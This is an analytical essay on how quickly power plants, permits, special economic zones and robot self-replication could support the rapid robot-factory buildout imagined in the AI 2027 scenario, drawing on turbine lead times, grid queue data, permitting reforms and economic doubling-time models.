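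GE Vernova (2026) expects to have at least 130 GW of gas turbines under contract by the end of the year, up from 100 GW in the first quarter (Martucci 2026). Siemens has a backlog of nearly 70 GW and is expanding its manufacturing (Penrod 2026). A Mitsubishi Power executive told S&P Global that yearly demand for gas-fired capacity had passed 100 GW, more than triple the average in the decade before Covid.

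Even large payments don't get a buyer gas turbines much sooner. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026) reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank has ordered slightly less than 8 GW for one site in Ohio and has already paid more than half the price. That is close to the amount of power ten million robots and their factories would need. GE Vernova doesn't expect shipments to increase much until 2028 and 2029.

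Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, says the wait for a large turbine is more than five years. He says turbine makers need more castings, floor space, assembly capacity and skilled workers. The castings are hard to make faster because turbine blades work in extremely hot gas, and few firms have the expertise to cast and coat them. New suppliers who start too quickly could make parts that wear out early. The coatings also contain yttrium, a rare earth that China exports only under licence.

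Turbine makers are also afraid of expanding too much. After the dot-com boom, they had far more factory capacity than orders, and GridLab (2026), an American energy research group, says they are still cautious about repeating that. As recently as 2022, forecasters expected turbine prices to fall by 5–10%, but Noble writes that average prices instead rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. A government could remove the fear of overexpansion by guaranteeing orders or paying for the factories, as American officials did for aircraft plants in 1940 and 1941.

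Much of the five-year wait for a gas turbine is spent queuing behind other customers. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, put the average wait at almost five years in 2025, up from about two in 2021, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). So two years is a better guide to how long a turbine takes when makers aren't overloaded. A government that gave robot zones priority might get turbines within two years by taking machines already on the production line. Data centres and power companies would then wait longer, as car buyers did in 1942.

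Wood Mackenzie expects waits for turbines to start falling by 2027 as new factory capacity opens. GE Vernova says it will have installed about 80% of the equipment for its expansion by the end of 2027, but new machines typically take another six to twelve months to reach their planned output. Even if expansion goes well, a turbine maker can't meet a sudden order within AI 2027's thirteen months unless it began expanding before the boom.

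### Which waits overlap

The table gives rough lead times for the equipment a power plant needs besides a turbine, and for other ways to generate power. The figures for transformers and switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects circuits, reflect market conditions in 2025.

| Item | Typical lead time | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbine | 18 to 36 months | Nothing but an order |
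| Large transformer | 2 to 3 years | A basic plant design |
| Switchgear | About a year, sometimes two | A basic plant design |
| American grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years | A site and a proposed plant |
| Long-distance power line in the United States | Often 10 years or more | A route and permits |
| Nuclear reactor | 5 to 7 years to build in China, about 10 at the last American plant | Permits and a prepared site |
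| Solar farm with batteries | 1 to 2 years to build | A site and, usually, a grid connection |

A connection takes so long because grid operators have to study how each new plant would affect the network. The developer files a request, the operator studies it, and the two sign an agreement. Then someone builds any new lines or substations the plant needs. In 2025 the median project took well over three years to go from request to agreement, and more than five to reach operation, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the latest study of these queues by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory.

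Developers were waiting to connect 2,061 GW of generation and storage, around 40 times what the country adds in a year. Most of it will probably never be built. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%.

Waits in the queues are getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that projects starting operation in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that started in 2025. Advanced Energy United's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026) gives 5 years for 2025, so the figure depends on which projects are counted. Either way, the wait is more than four times as long as the scenario's whole robot buildout.

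The time needed to start a new power plant depends heavily on whether the waits for the grid connection and the turbine overlap. If a company asks for a connection and orders a large turbine on the same day, both arrive after about five years, and the plant might start a year later. If the company orders the turbine only after signing a connection agreement, the plant starts after about nine years. Most developers have good reason to wait, since so few projects get built. A buyer with trillions of dollars could order everything at once and accept some waste.

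It could also buy projects that are further along. By Berkeley Lab's count, 536 GW of the waiting capacity has a draft or signed agreement, including 18% of the waiting gas capacity and 32% of the solar. Enough of these projects would be ready or nearly ready to build to supply 10 GW many times over. Solar farms look especially useful because builders can get panels and batteries quickly and don't need a turbine.

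Transformers are harder to avoid, because almost every power plant and large factory needs at least one. Manufacturers design many of the largest ones for a particular site and wind them by hand. Penrod reports that Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030, while GE Vernova expects factories it bought in February 2026 to increase their output substantially in 2028. Planners could shorten the wait by standardising designs, so that a transformer meant for one site could be used at another.

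### On-site power in Memphis

Some data-centre builders have avoided the grid queue by generating their own power. The best-known example is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI moved into an empty appliance factory in 2024. According to Elon Musk, xAI had 100,000 AI chips running there 122 days after work began.

A cluster of that size needs about 150 megawatts (MW), but the local grid could at first supply only a small part of that, so xAI ran gas turbines on trailers beside the building. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial pictures showing 35 turbines, which it estimated could generate about 420 MW. xAI also installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth out the sudden changes in demand when thousands of chips start or stop together. A new substation was supplying 150 MW from the grid about a year after the project became public.

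xAI bought the site of a former power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and installed turbines there to power its second Memphis data centre. On-site generation is therefore no longer just a stopgap for the company.

The extra cost is small compared with the value of starting early. At Noble's price of $3,000 per kilowatt, a gigawatt of gas turbines costs $3 billion, while a gigawatt of AI data centre costs around $40 billion or more, mostly for chips. Small turbines turn roughly 35% of the energy in their fuel into electricity, compared with about 60% for a modern plant that also uses the waste heat to drive a steam turbine, so they burn about 1.7 times as much gas for the same output. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, running a gigawatt of small turbines all year would cost about $140 million more in fuel.

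Gas turbines also pollute the air for people living nearby. They emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and the Memphis site is close to mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had heavy industry and poor air. xAI ran turbines without air permits, arguing that temporary machines didn't need them. In June 2025 the civil rights organisation NAACP said it intended to sue, and in July the county approved 15 turbines for permanent use. The dispute didn't shut down the data centre, which suggests that a zone with government backing could use the same method.

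Doing this at the scale of a robot boom would be much harder. xAI got its turbines within weeks because rental companies already owned them. The rental fleet is limited, and Noble says new small turbines now take 18 to 36 months to get. Supplying 10 GW would take 400 turbines of 25 MW each. American buyers ordered 427 turbines of all sizes in 2025, including those for ordinary power plants.

Data-centre builders are already struggling to get enough power equipment. *Meeting the Moment*, an article in the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, cites a Bloomberg finding that between a third and a half of the American data centres planned for 2026 would probably be delayed or cancelled. Only 5 GW of the planned 12–16 GW was under construction, and the article gives the turbine shortage as a leading reason. Planners in the scenario would have to outbid these builders, use diesel generators and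 other less efficient machines, or move power from existing users.

### What China and the United States add each year

China builds power plants about ten times as fast as the United States. The table uses approximate national totals for 2025. Its last two rows account for solar panels and wind turbines producing far less than their full capacity on average, and for batteries generating no electricity.

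| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2025 | About 540 GW | A little over 50 GW |
| Solar panels | 315 GW | 27 GW |
| Wind turbines | 120 GW | 7 GW |
| Average power the additions could generate | About 115 GW | About 12 GW |
| As a share of the country's average generation | 10% | 2–3% |

China's total generating capacity rose by 16%, a rate that would double it in less than five years. Its electricity use grew only about 5%, and would take 14 years to double at that rate. Some of the new solar and wind power replaced coal power, and some could not be used when it was available. China's power plants could therefore support faster industrial growth than they do now, at least for a while, by burning more coal.

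The United States might add a lot more capacity in 2026. The energy data company Enverus estimates in *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* that 95 GW was under construction and likely to start up that year, nearly double the 2025 additions. Developers had hoped to start almost 600 GW. Much of any increase would be solar farms and batteries, so generation would rise by much less than 95 GW suggests.

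China also builds long-distance power lines faster than the United States. Its state grid companies routinely take only a few years to build high-voltage lines from sunny, windy western provinces to eastern cities. SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to get from first proposal to the start of construction, mostly because of permits and route disputes. American zones could reduce the need for new lines by putting factories beside power plants, but the factories would be further from suppliers and workers.

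### Binder's four-year doubling

Full automation would need a far larger rise in electricity generation than either country has planned. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, supposes that AI can do all human cognitive work and, through robots, physical work too. He estimates that generation would then double in about four years, and again in another two.

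*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* bases its estimate on American government tables that record what each industry buys from every other. Its model divides the economy into 71 sectors and has a planner choose where to invest, using today's production methods and without letting people's consumption fall. In the model, machinery and metal output double within months because these industries are a small part of the present economy and the planner can direct a lot of investment to them. Electricity output grows more slowly because the power industry is already large and each new plant needs a lot of equipment.

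| Assumption | First doubling | Second doubling, total time | Third doubling, total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI replace workers, machines run their present hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Robots and AI replace workers, machines run around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

Both rows assume that new plants start working the moment someone pays for them. With realistic construction delays, averaging 0.3 to 0.5 years, the first doubling in the round-the-clock case takes about 4 years instead of 2.4. Binder's four years therefore requires either no delays or machines that run around the clock. With ordinary hours and the same delays, the first doubling would probably take closer to six years. Some equipment, such as solar panels, can't run around the clock.

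The assumed delays look short for gas. Even in 2021, before the order books filled, buyers waited about two years for a turbine and then still had to install it. Solar farms are closer to the model's assumptions, but they need more equipment for each unit of electricity. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, electricity becomes the sector that limits growth when solar panels supply the power. It takes 1.6 years to recover what went into it, longer than any other sector.

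Present American growth is far below Binder's rate. Doubling generation in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling it again in two requires 41%. The Department of Energy cites an official forecast that American demand will grow 1.7% a year in the short term, and at that rate demand would take 41 years to double. But Binder is describing an economy with unlimited labour and a strong reason to invest, so this comparison is weak evidence about what is physically possible.

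The world's solar factories could make enough panels to double American electricity generation in four years. Builders would have to add about 125 GW of average output each year, ten times what they added in 2025. At the output of a good American site, that would take about 500 GW of panels a year, and at the end of 2023 the factories could already make more than twice that. Gas turbines couldn't provide most of the new output, since buyers worldwide ordered about 100 GW of them in 2025, the most in recent years.

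Batteries would be a tighter constraint. Supplying solar power through the night might take 14 hours of storage, or about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. That is almost as much as the world now makes, and most of today's batteries go into cars. Gas and coal plants could cover some nights, and some factories could run only in daylight, but battery production would still have to grow a great deal. Installing ten times as many panels would also take many more workers, though early robots might do this work reasonably well, since it is repetitive and takes place outdoors on prepared ground.

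China's record makes Binder's first doubling more believable. Without superintelligence or robot labour, China already adds enough capacity each year to raise its generation by about 10%, roughly half the rate Binder's doubling requires. It could plausibly double generation in four years if automation came quickly and the government put growth above everything else. The United States would need a much sharper break with recent experience.

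AI 2027 requires electricity supply to grow faster still, but at first only inside the zones. If the zones used 10 GW at the end of 2028 and their power use doubled every year along with their total output, they would need another 10 GW in 2029, 20 GW in 2030, 40 GW in 2031 and 80 GW in 2032. If all the zones were in the United States, the 2029 increase would use nearly all the generation the country now adds in a year, and the 2030 increase would exceed it. China's present building rate could keep up until 2033, when the zones would need another 160 GW. Before then, American zones would have to build power plants several times faster than the country does now, or take power from homes and other industries.

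## How much time would waiving permits save?

Waiving every permit could save years on an American mine or power line, but it would save little time on a converted car plant, which already has most of its approvals. It also can't explain the speed of the buildout in AI 2027, which assumes factories are converted five times faster than in World War II. Wartime factories needed no federal environmental review, because Congress passed the main environmental laws decades later, yet Ford still took about twenty months to deliver its first two dozen bombers from Willow Run.

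### Which approvals a project needs

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of anything they do, fund or approve. A private factory on private land avoids this review unless it takes federal money or needs a federal permit, for example to fill in wetlands. Projects that rarely do harm get a categorical exclusion, which needs little paperwork. Those likely to have significant effects need a full environmental impact statement, and the rest get an environmental assessment, a fairly short study.

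About 99% of federal reviews take one of the two shorter routes, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The median full statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, down from 3.6 in 2019. Agencies finished 1,903 statements between 2010 and 2024, and only 118 of them (6%) took a year or less.

The table combines these figures with rougher ones for other approvals. Nobody collects national statistics on zoning.

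| Approval | Which projects need it | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Full federal impact statement | About 1% of federal reviews, including many large mines and long power lines | Median of 2.2 years |
| Federal environmental assessment | Smaller projects with federal land, money or permits | 9.6 months on average for transport projects |
| Major air permit | Large new sources of pollution, such as big gas power plants | 12 to 18 months |
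| Minor air permit from the state | Most other factories with emissions | A few months |
| Approval of a mining plan | Mines on federal land | About 2 years on average |
| Local zoning | Nearly every site | Weeks on industrial land, a year or more for a contested rezoning |
| State approval of a route | Long power lines, in each state they cross | One to several years |
| Grid connection | Power plants and large users | About 5 years for a power plant |

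The mining figure comes from the Government Accountability Office, which examined 68 plans that federal agencies approved between 2010 and 2014. Approval took from about a month to more than eleven years.

A company can apply for most of these permits at once, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the individual times. A robot plant would also be easier to permit than most factories. The paint shop causes much of a car plant's air pollution, and a humanoid maker hardly needs one. On a site already zoned for industry, a robot maker might need only a minor air permit, building permits and a power supply.

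People disagree about how much delay permits cause overall. Energy Secretary Chris Wright says more than a trillion dollars of funded projects are stuck waiting for permits, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends environmental rules, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. Both claims can be true, since a few very large projects can account for a lot of money.

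### Waiting and building at Micron

Micron, the American memory maker, announced two chip plants within about a month of each other in 2022, one beside its headquarters in Boise, Idaho, and the other on a new site in Clay, New York. It held a groundbreaking in Boise that September. Crews were already building during the federal review that came with its chip subsidy.

In New York, Micron needed permission to fill in roughly 200 acres of wetland, as well as a full state and federal review. It broke ground in January 2026, 39 months after announcing the project. Crews could cut down trees only in winter, when endangered bats weren't roosting in them, so a few weeks' delay to a permit could hold up the work for most of a year.

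The next table compares these plants with three other projects. The last column shows the share of each project's total time that passed before construction began, which is roughly the most a waiver could have saved.

| Project | Wait before construction | Construction to first output | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's robot line in Fremont, a conversion | None visible | 5½ months | About zero |
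| Micron, Idaho | None visible | Almost 5 years, planned | About zero |
| Micron, New York | 39 months | 4 to 5 years, planned | About 40% |
| Thacker Pass lithium mine, Nevada | 38 months | Almost 5 years, planned | 40% |
| SunZia power line, New Mexico to Arizona | About 17 years | About 3 years | 85% |

The wait in New York overlapped very little with construction. Micron could design the plant and the county could assemble the land during the wait, but the time from groundbreaking to the first chips is still about as long as in Idaho. Permits didn't account for all 39 months, because memory prices collapsed in 2023 and Micron cut its spending, so it had less reason to hurry.

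The Thacker Pass mine shows that construction can be delayed for years even after a quick review. Federal officials opened the full review in January 2020 and approved the mine a year later, faster than almost any other. The company then needed state permits and had to defend the approval in court, and it didn't start construction until March 2023. It committed to building the whole first phase only in 2025, after securing a federal loan.

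None of the four greenfield projects would have been finished within AI 2027's thirteen months even if they had needed no permits. The ordinary factories that would make robots are much quicker to build than chip plants or mines. A waiver might save between a few months and a year on such a factory in the United States.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

American rules loosened a great deal in these two years. The *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026) lists the main federal changes, including the April 2025 repeal of the regulations that governed how every agency carried out environmental reviews. Since July 2025, developers have also been able to pay 125% of a review's cost to get a full environmental impact statement within a year or an environmental assessment within 180 days. A company with trillions of dollars would readily pay that, but a year is still nearly all the time the scenario allows.

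The Supreme Court made environmental reviews harder to challenge in May 2025. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah, the justices ruled that judges must defer to agencies on how much a review should cover. The agency didn't have to examine the extra drilling and refining that the railway might lead to.

The Trump administration went furthest with energy and mining. Citing a national energy emergency, the Interior Department said in April 2025 that it would finish environmental assessments in 14 days and full environmental impact statements in about 28. It approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review, but the owner didn't break ground until more than five months later. The mine was an easy case, since miners had worked the site before and the plan disturbed only about three new acres.

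In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and the chips and power equipment that supply them, and to offer federal land for them. The order doesn't cover robot factories, though a president could add them with another order. The Energy Department had already picked out sites it owned and hoped to have data centres running on some by the end of 2027, over two and a half years after it first asked for proposals. Large projects evidently still take a long time without a private landowner or much of the review.

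Some states have also loosened their own rules. In 2025 California exempted advanced manufacturing on industrial land from its environmental review law, which is often stricter than the federal one. A robot plant in Fremont might well qualify. West Virginia stopped local governments from using zoning to block certain large data centres and the power plants that serve them.

The biggest change came on December 3, 2026, when Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement On Permitting Reform Text* (2026) called the September draft the most substantial change to NEPA since 1969. Congress had already set the draft's main deadlines in 2023: two years for a full statement and one for an assessment. In 2024 agencies finished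 only 41% of full statements within two years, although they had started many of them before the deadline existed.

The new limits on lawsuits probably matter more. Opponents now have 150 days to sue under NEPA instead of six years, and courts can't block projects or cancel their approvals, according to Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*. Under the slightly softer September draft, courts would in most cases have left a permit in force while the agency corrected its mistakes, according to the law firm Akin's *Senate Unveils Bipartisan Comprehensive Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). The draft also exempted projects with little or no federal funding or involvement from NEPA.

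Limiting lawsuits makes fast reviews safer for developers. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that favours free markets, found that agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face lawsuits as other agencies. This is only a correlation, and the Forest Service may handle more disputed projects. But if rushed reviews lose in court more often, speeding up reviews without limiting lawsuits would save less time than it appears.

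The largest time savings could be for power lines. Mint cites an analysis by the Natural Resources Defense Council, which opposed the bill, that found high-voltage lines that used to take a decade or more could take half as long. Even five years would be far too long to wait during a robot boom.

### Shenzhen and the zones that failed

China created its best-known special economic zone in Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, in 1980. By official figures, the city's output rose from 270 million yuan that year, about $180 million, to 17.2 billion in 1990. That is a 64-fold rise, or a doubling every 20 months, though part of it was inflation. The population grew from about 330,000 to around two million.

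China opened three other zones at about the same time with broadly similar privileges. The table shows inflation-adjusted growth from 1980 to 1984, using figures published by World Bank researchers.

| Place | Yearly growth in total output | Doubling time of total output |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 58% | 18 months |
| Zhuhai | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Xiamen | 13% | 6 years |
| Shantou | 9% | 8 years |
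| China as a whole | About 10% | 7 years |

Looser rules can't explain the gap between 58% and 9%. Shenzhen bordered Hong Kong, whose manufacturers were looking for cheap land and workers, and it got far more investment. Even in its best years, when it was starting from almost nothing, Shenzhen took about 18 months to double its output. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect zones that already make millions of robots to double their output in a year or less.

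Zones elsewhere have a mixed record. The United Nations counted nearly 5,400 of them in 147 economies in 2019. Susanne Frick, Andrés Rodríguez-Pose and Michael Wong used satellite pictures of night-time lights to track growth in 346 zones in 22 emerging economies. Most did not keep growing faster than the country around them. Larger zones and those closer to large markets did better, while tax breaks made little difference. In India, the national auditor reported in 2014 that developers had started operations on only about 62% of the land set aside for zones.

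These zones mostly failed because too few companies wanted to be there or because roads and power were poor. A superintelligence with trillions of dollars to spend would not have trouble filling a zone, but it could still be delayed by having to build roads, ports and power stations before the factories were much use.

Current proposals are mostly for data centres. Britain named its first AI Growth Zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire, in January 2025, and has since added sites in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. The British government promises these zones faster planning decisions and help with grid connections, and it asked for sites that could draw at least 500 MW by 2030. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 MW planned for 2026. In the Emirates the government controls the land, the power company and the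 permits, so a zone there has much less to waive.

The closest American proposal to the scenario's zones is Trump's 2023 campaign promise of up to ten "Freedom Cities" on federal land. In 2025, investors lobbied for a law that would exempt such cities from many federal rules. Much of the federal land suitable for them is in the West, far from car plants and their suppliers, and often short of water.

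### What emergency powers can do

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make suppliers fill some orders before others. The president can also use it to lend to or invest in factories needed for defence. The act could help zones get transformers and turbines, but other customers would have to wait longer. It doesn't cancel environmental or zoning laws. Trump used it in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators, a week after the company had announced that it would.

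The president can't simply take over factories either. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power.

Congress has passed a near-total waiver once, for barriers on the Mexican border. Since 2005 the Secretary of Homeland Security has been able to waive any law that would delay construction, and courts can hear only constitutional objections. During Trump's first term, crews built about 450 miles, mostly to replace older barriers. Work went slowly in Texas, where most border land is private and the government had to go to court to buy it. Congress could write a similar law for robot zones. Without one, a presidential order couldn't remove a county's zoning rules or a state's air permits on private land.

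### Texas pauses its data centres

Some states were adding rules while the federal government was loosening its own. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's main grid until regulators had audited their use of power and water, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Less than a year earlier, he had called Texas the centre of American AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. New York had already imposed a one-year halt on similar projects in July.

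In September Abbott also stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing permits to data centres. The agency resumed on November 16, but the grid pause was apparently still in force on November 28, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep data centres on hold until lawmakers passed stricter rules. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Democrats and Republicans had fought local projects all year over power, water and pollution.

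The pause had large gaps. It didn't cover data centres that generate their own power or those in parts of Texas outside the main grid, according to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX got an air permit for a $24 billion data centre within days of the agency resuming work. On-site gas turbines, which xAI used in Memphis to avoid waiting for the grid, would also let a robot zone avoid a pause like this one.

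Some of the pressure has reached Congress. The new permitting law makes data centres pay for the power lines and other grid upgrades they need. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon sought a vote on banning data centres from public land, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*. Democrats, many of whom thought the bill went too far, will control both chambers from January 2027, so another large waiver would be harder to pass in ordinary times.

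### The waived rules in AI 2027

Congress took nine weeks to get the permitting bill from its published text to the president's desk, after senators had spent years negotiating it. A frightened government can move much faster. If officials believed China was building terrifying new weapons, they might pass a law like the border waiver in days.

AI 2027 makes waiving permits harder than it needs to be. In October 2027 of the scenario, a leaked memo about a dangerous AI sets off a public backlash, Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. Within about a year, the same government is waiving rules for factories that an AI runs. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the change mostly to fear of China and Agent-5's skill at persuasion. In Texas, a governor who had welcomed AI companies turned against their projects in an election year, even though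 the complaints were much milder than in the scenario.

Zones might reduce the opposition by keeping the factories away from most voters. Kokotajlo told an interviewer in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) that if people kept AI under control, most of their lives might look much the same, with zones full of robot factories nearby. China's local governments already compete for factories, so Chinese zones would probably face less resistance than American ones.

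A government could also save most of the time without waiving any permits, by approving sites, zoning land and studying wetlands before the boom. Builders could then start on the first day. Several American states keep industrial sites ready in this way. A planner without such sites would gain more from a waiver, but would still need time to find land, survey it and design the plants.

Robot factories might be more popular than data centres at first. A finished data centre employs few people, while the zones in AI 2027 start out with many well-paid human workers. Their popularity would probably fade as robots took over the work, at about the time the zones needed more land.

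## How fast could output double once robots build robots?

If robots could do all the work of building robots and factories, an economy using present methods could probably double its output every one to two and a half years. The American economy would need several years to reach that pace, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. In AI 2027, special economic zones double their output in a year or less from the end of 2028, which is at the fast end of the estimates. This pace is more plausible while the zones are small and can buy equipment from outside.

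### Why workers stop being the limit

A clothing factory that buys a second sewing machine makes no more shirts unless it also hires someone to run it. The same is true of a whole economy. Its capital (the buildings, machines and other equipment that firms use to make things) is only useful with enough people to operate it. A simple formula shows what happens if that limit goes away:

growth rate = (share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of capital) − share of capital that wears out each year

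Suppose capital is worth 2.5 times yearly output and 5% of it wears out each year. If people reinvest 20% of output, the formula gives growth of 3% a year. Reinvesting 80% would give 27%, doubling output in less than three years.

No country today puts most of its output into building more factories, because most of the extra factories would have nobody to work in them. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would remove the labor shortage because factories can make them. The owners of a new plant could buy its workforce along with its machines, then use its output to build another plant. This wouldn't require new inventions, since each plant could be a copy of the last.

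Once robots build robots, the growth rate depends on how quickly capital, such as robots and factories, can produce new capital of equal value. Published estimates differ mainly in how much of the supply chain they count.

### A car plant and its suppliers

Kokotajlo and colleagues base their estimate on a single car plant, which makes its own weight in cars in under half a year but depends on many suppliers.

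Tesla planned to invest $7.25 billion in its Shanghai plant. If the plant sells 750,000 cars a year at about $30,000 each, its revenue is $22.5 billion, enough to cover that investment in four months, which is close to the estimate based on weight. But car makers usually spend around three-quarters of their revenue on parts and materials from other firms, so the plant itself adds only about $5.6 billion of value a year and takes about 15 months to match its cost. Its suppliers also have to expand, and a steel mill or a power station generally needs more capital per dollar of revenue than an assembly plant.

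### Manufacturing as a whole

Forethought's estimate from value added covers all of American manufacturing. Value added is what firms' products are worth beyond what the firms paid their suppliers. By Forethought's figures, American manufacturers add $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of capital, or about 48 cents a year per dollar of capital. (Forethought's page prints both figures in billions, which is too small for the whole sector.)

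At that rate, manufacturing takes about 2.1 years to produce output worth as much as its capital. That capital could double sooner, because each new factory adds to output as soon as it opens. If manufacturers reinvested everything, nothing wore out and new factories opened without delay, capital would grow at a continuous rate of 0.48 a year and double in about 1.4 years.

Factories don't open at once, so suppose capacity that firms pay for today starts working L years later. The growth in capital now then depends on how much capital there was L years ago. If capital grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller at that time by a factor of e^(gL), where e is about 2.718. The growth rate therefore has to satisfy:

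g × e^(gL) = 0.48

The table gives doubling times for several delays. The last column adds wear of 10% a year, a rough allowance for machines that firms have to replace.

| Delay before new capacity works | Doubling time with no wear | Doubling time with 10% wear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| 6 months | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 2 years | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |

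Lengthening the delay between spending and production from zero to two years adds only about a year to the doubling time, because planners order the next wave of plants before the last wave opens. Builders also spend the money gradually, so the average delay is only about half the construction time. A chip plant that takes 22 months to build therefore belongs near the one-year row.

Working hours matter more. If robots ran the same machines for twice as many hours, each dollar of capital would produce 96 cents a year instead of 48. With a one-year delay and no wear, the doubling time would fall from 2.0 years to about 1.25.

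The estimate leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers depend on. These would also have to grow, and they need a great deal of capital. In addition, much of what manufacturers make is food, medicine and other goods that can't be used to build factories, so production would first have to shift towards machinery and metals.

### A robot that pays for itself

Forethought's other estimate starts from the profit on a single robot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a humanoid robot able to replace workers would return 200% a year and pay for itself in less than six months. At a price of $100,000, the robot would have to earn about $23 for every hour of the year. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour, so the robot would cover its price in six weeks.

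If owners spent all their earnings on more robots, the stock of robots could double within months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats this as a soft lower limit on the speed of growth, because outside investors would also pay for robots until buyers had enough of them.

However, the payback time is a much better guide to how badly people would want robots than to how fast anyone could build them. A robot earns $30 an hour only while human workers are scarce and the robot has tools, materials and a building to work in. As robots became common, they would earn less. At $5 an hour, Binder's robot would take about eight months to pay for itself. The calculation also assumes that makers can always turn the earnings into more robots at the same price, but reducers would probably run short early on.

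Denain and Rivière estimate that yearly robot production, averaged across all types, now doubles about every three years. They don't expect it to grow much faster until new factories open, no matter how profitable robots become.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) tentatively suggests that, with present physical technology and plenty of AI labour, self-replicating robots would have a doubling time on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade. It notes that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

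### Binder's model of 402 industries

Binder's model counts the suppliers directly, using the same government input-output tables as his electricity forecast. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

A made-up economy with two industries shows how the method works. Suppose that producing a dollar's worth of machines each year takes one dollar of capital and 10 cents of electricity, and that producing a dollar's worth of electricity each year takes five dollars of capital. If we count only the machine industry, each dollar of capital makes another dollar of capital in a year, and continuous reinvestment doubles the total in about eight months. But the 10 cents of electricity takes another 50 cents of capital, so each dollar of machines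 per year takes $1.50 of capital altogether, and the doubling time rises to about 12 months.

Binder does the same calculation with 402 industries, using 2017 tables, the latest with that much detail. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the mix of industries that grows fastest when an economy reinvests everything it makes. In that mix, machinery, metals and construction are much larger than today, and consumer goods and services much smaller.

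In Binder's model, robots and computers replace every worker, and firms have to buy them. In the technical version, *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* (2026), he assumes that a computer server with its share of a data centre costs about $425,000 and can do the thinking of more than a hundred workers, and that technology does not otherwise improve. The table shows the results, with the first three doubling times calculated from his growth rates.

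| Assumption | Doubling time of total output |
|---|---|
| Workers cost nothing, present working hours | 14 months |
| Firms pay for robots and computers, present hours | 15 months |
| Firms pay for robots and computers, plants run at emergency hours | 10 to 11 months |
| Robots and computers cost ten times as much, present hours | Just over 2 years |
| Realistic building delays | Well under 2 years |
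| People consume half of output | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear replace fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

The growth rate depends much more on factories and equipment than on the cost of the robots and computers that replace workers. Binder writes that robots and computers could cost ten times as much without slowing growth significantly, but at present working hours that increase lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to more than 24. Growth could therefore be slower if early robots are expensive or wear out quickly.

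Running out of metals would slow growth only slightly. Binder expects miners to need two to three times as much equipment per ton of copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings, but mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves worth extracting at today's prices.

For his shortest construction times, he assumes that robot crews work around the clock and finish factories in three to six months. His best present-day example is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which he says took 168 days to build.

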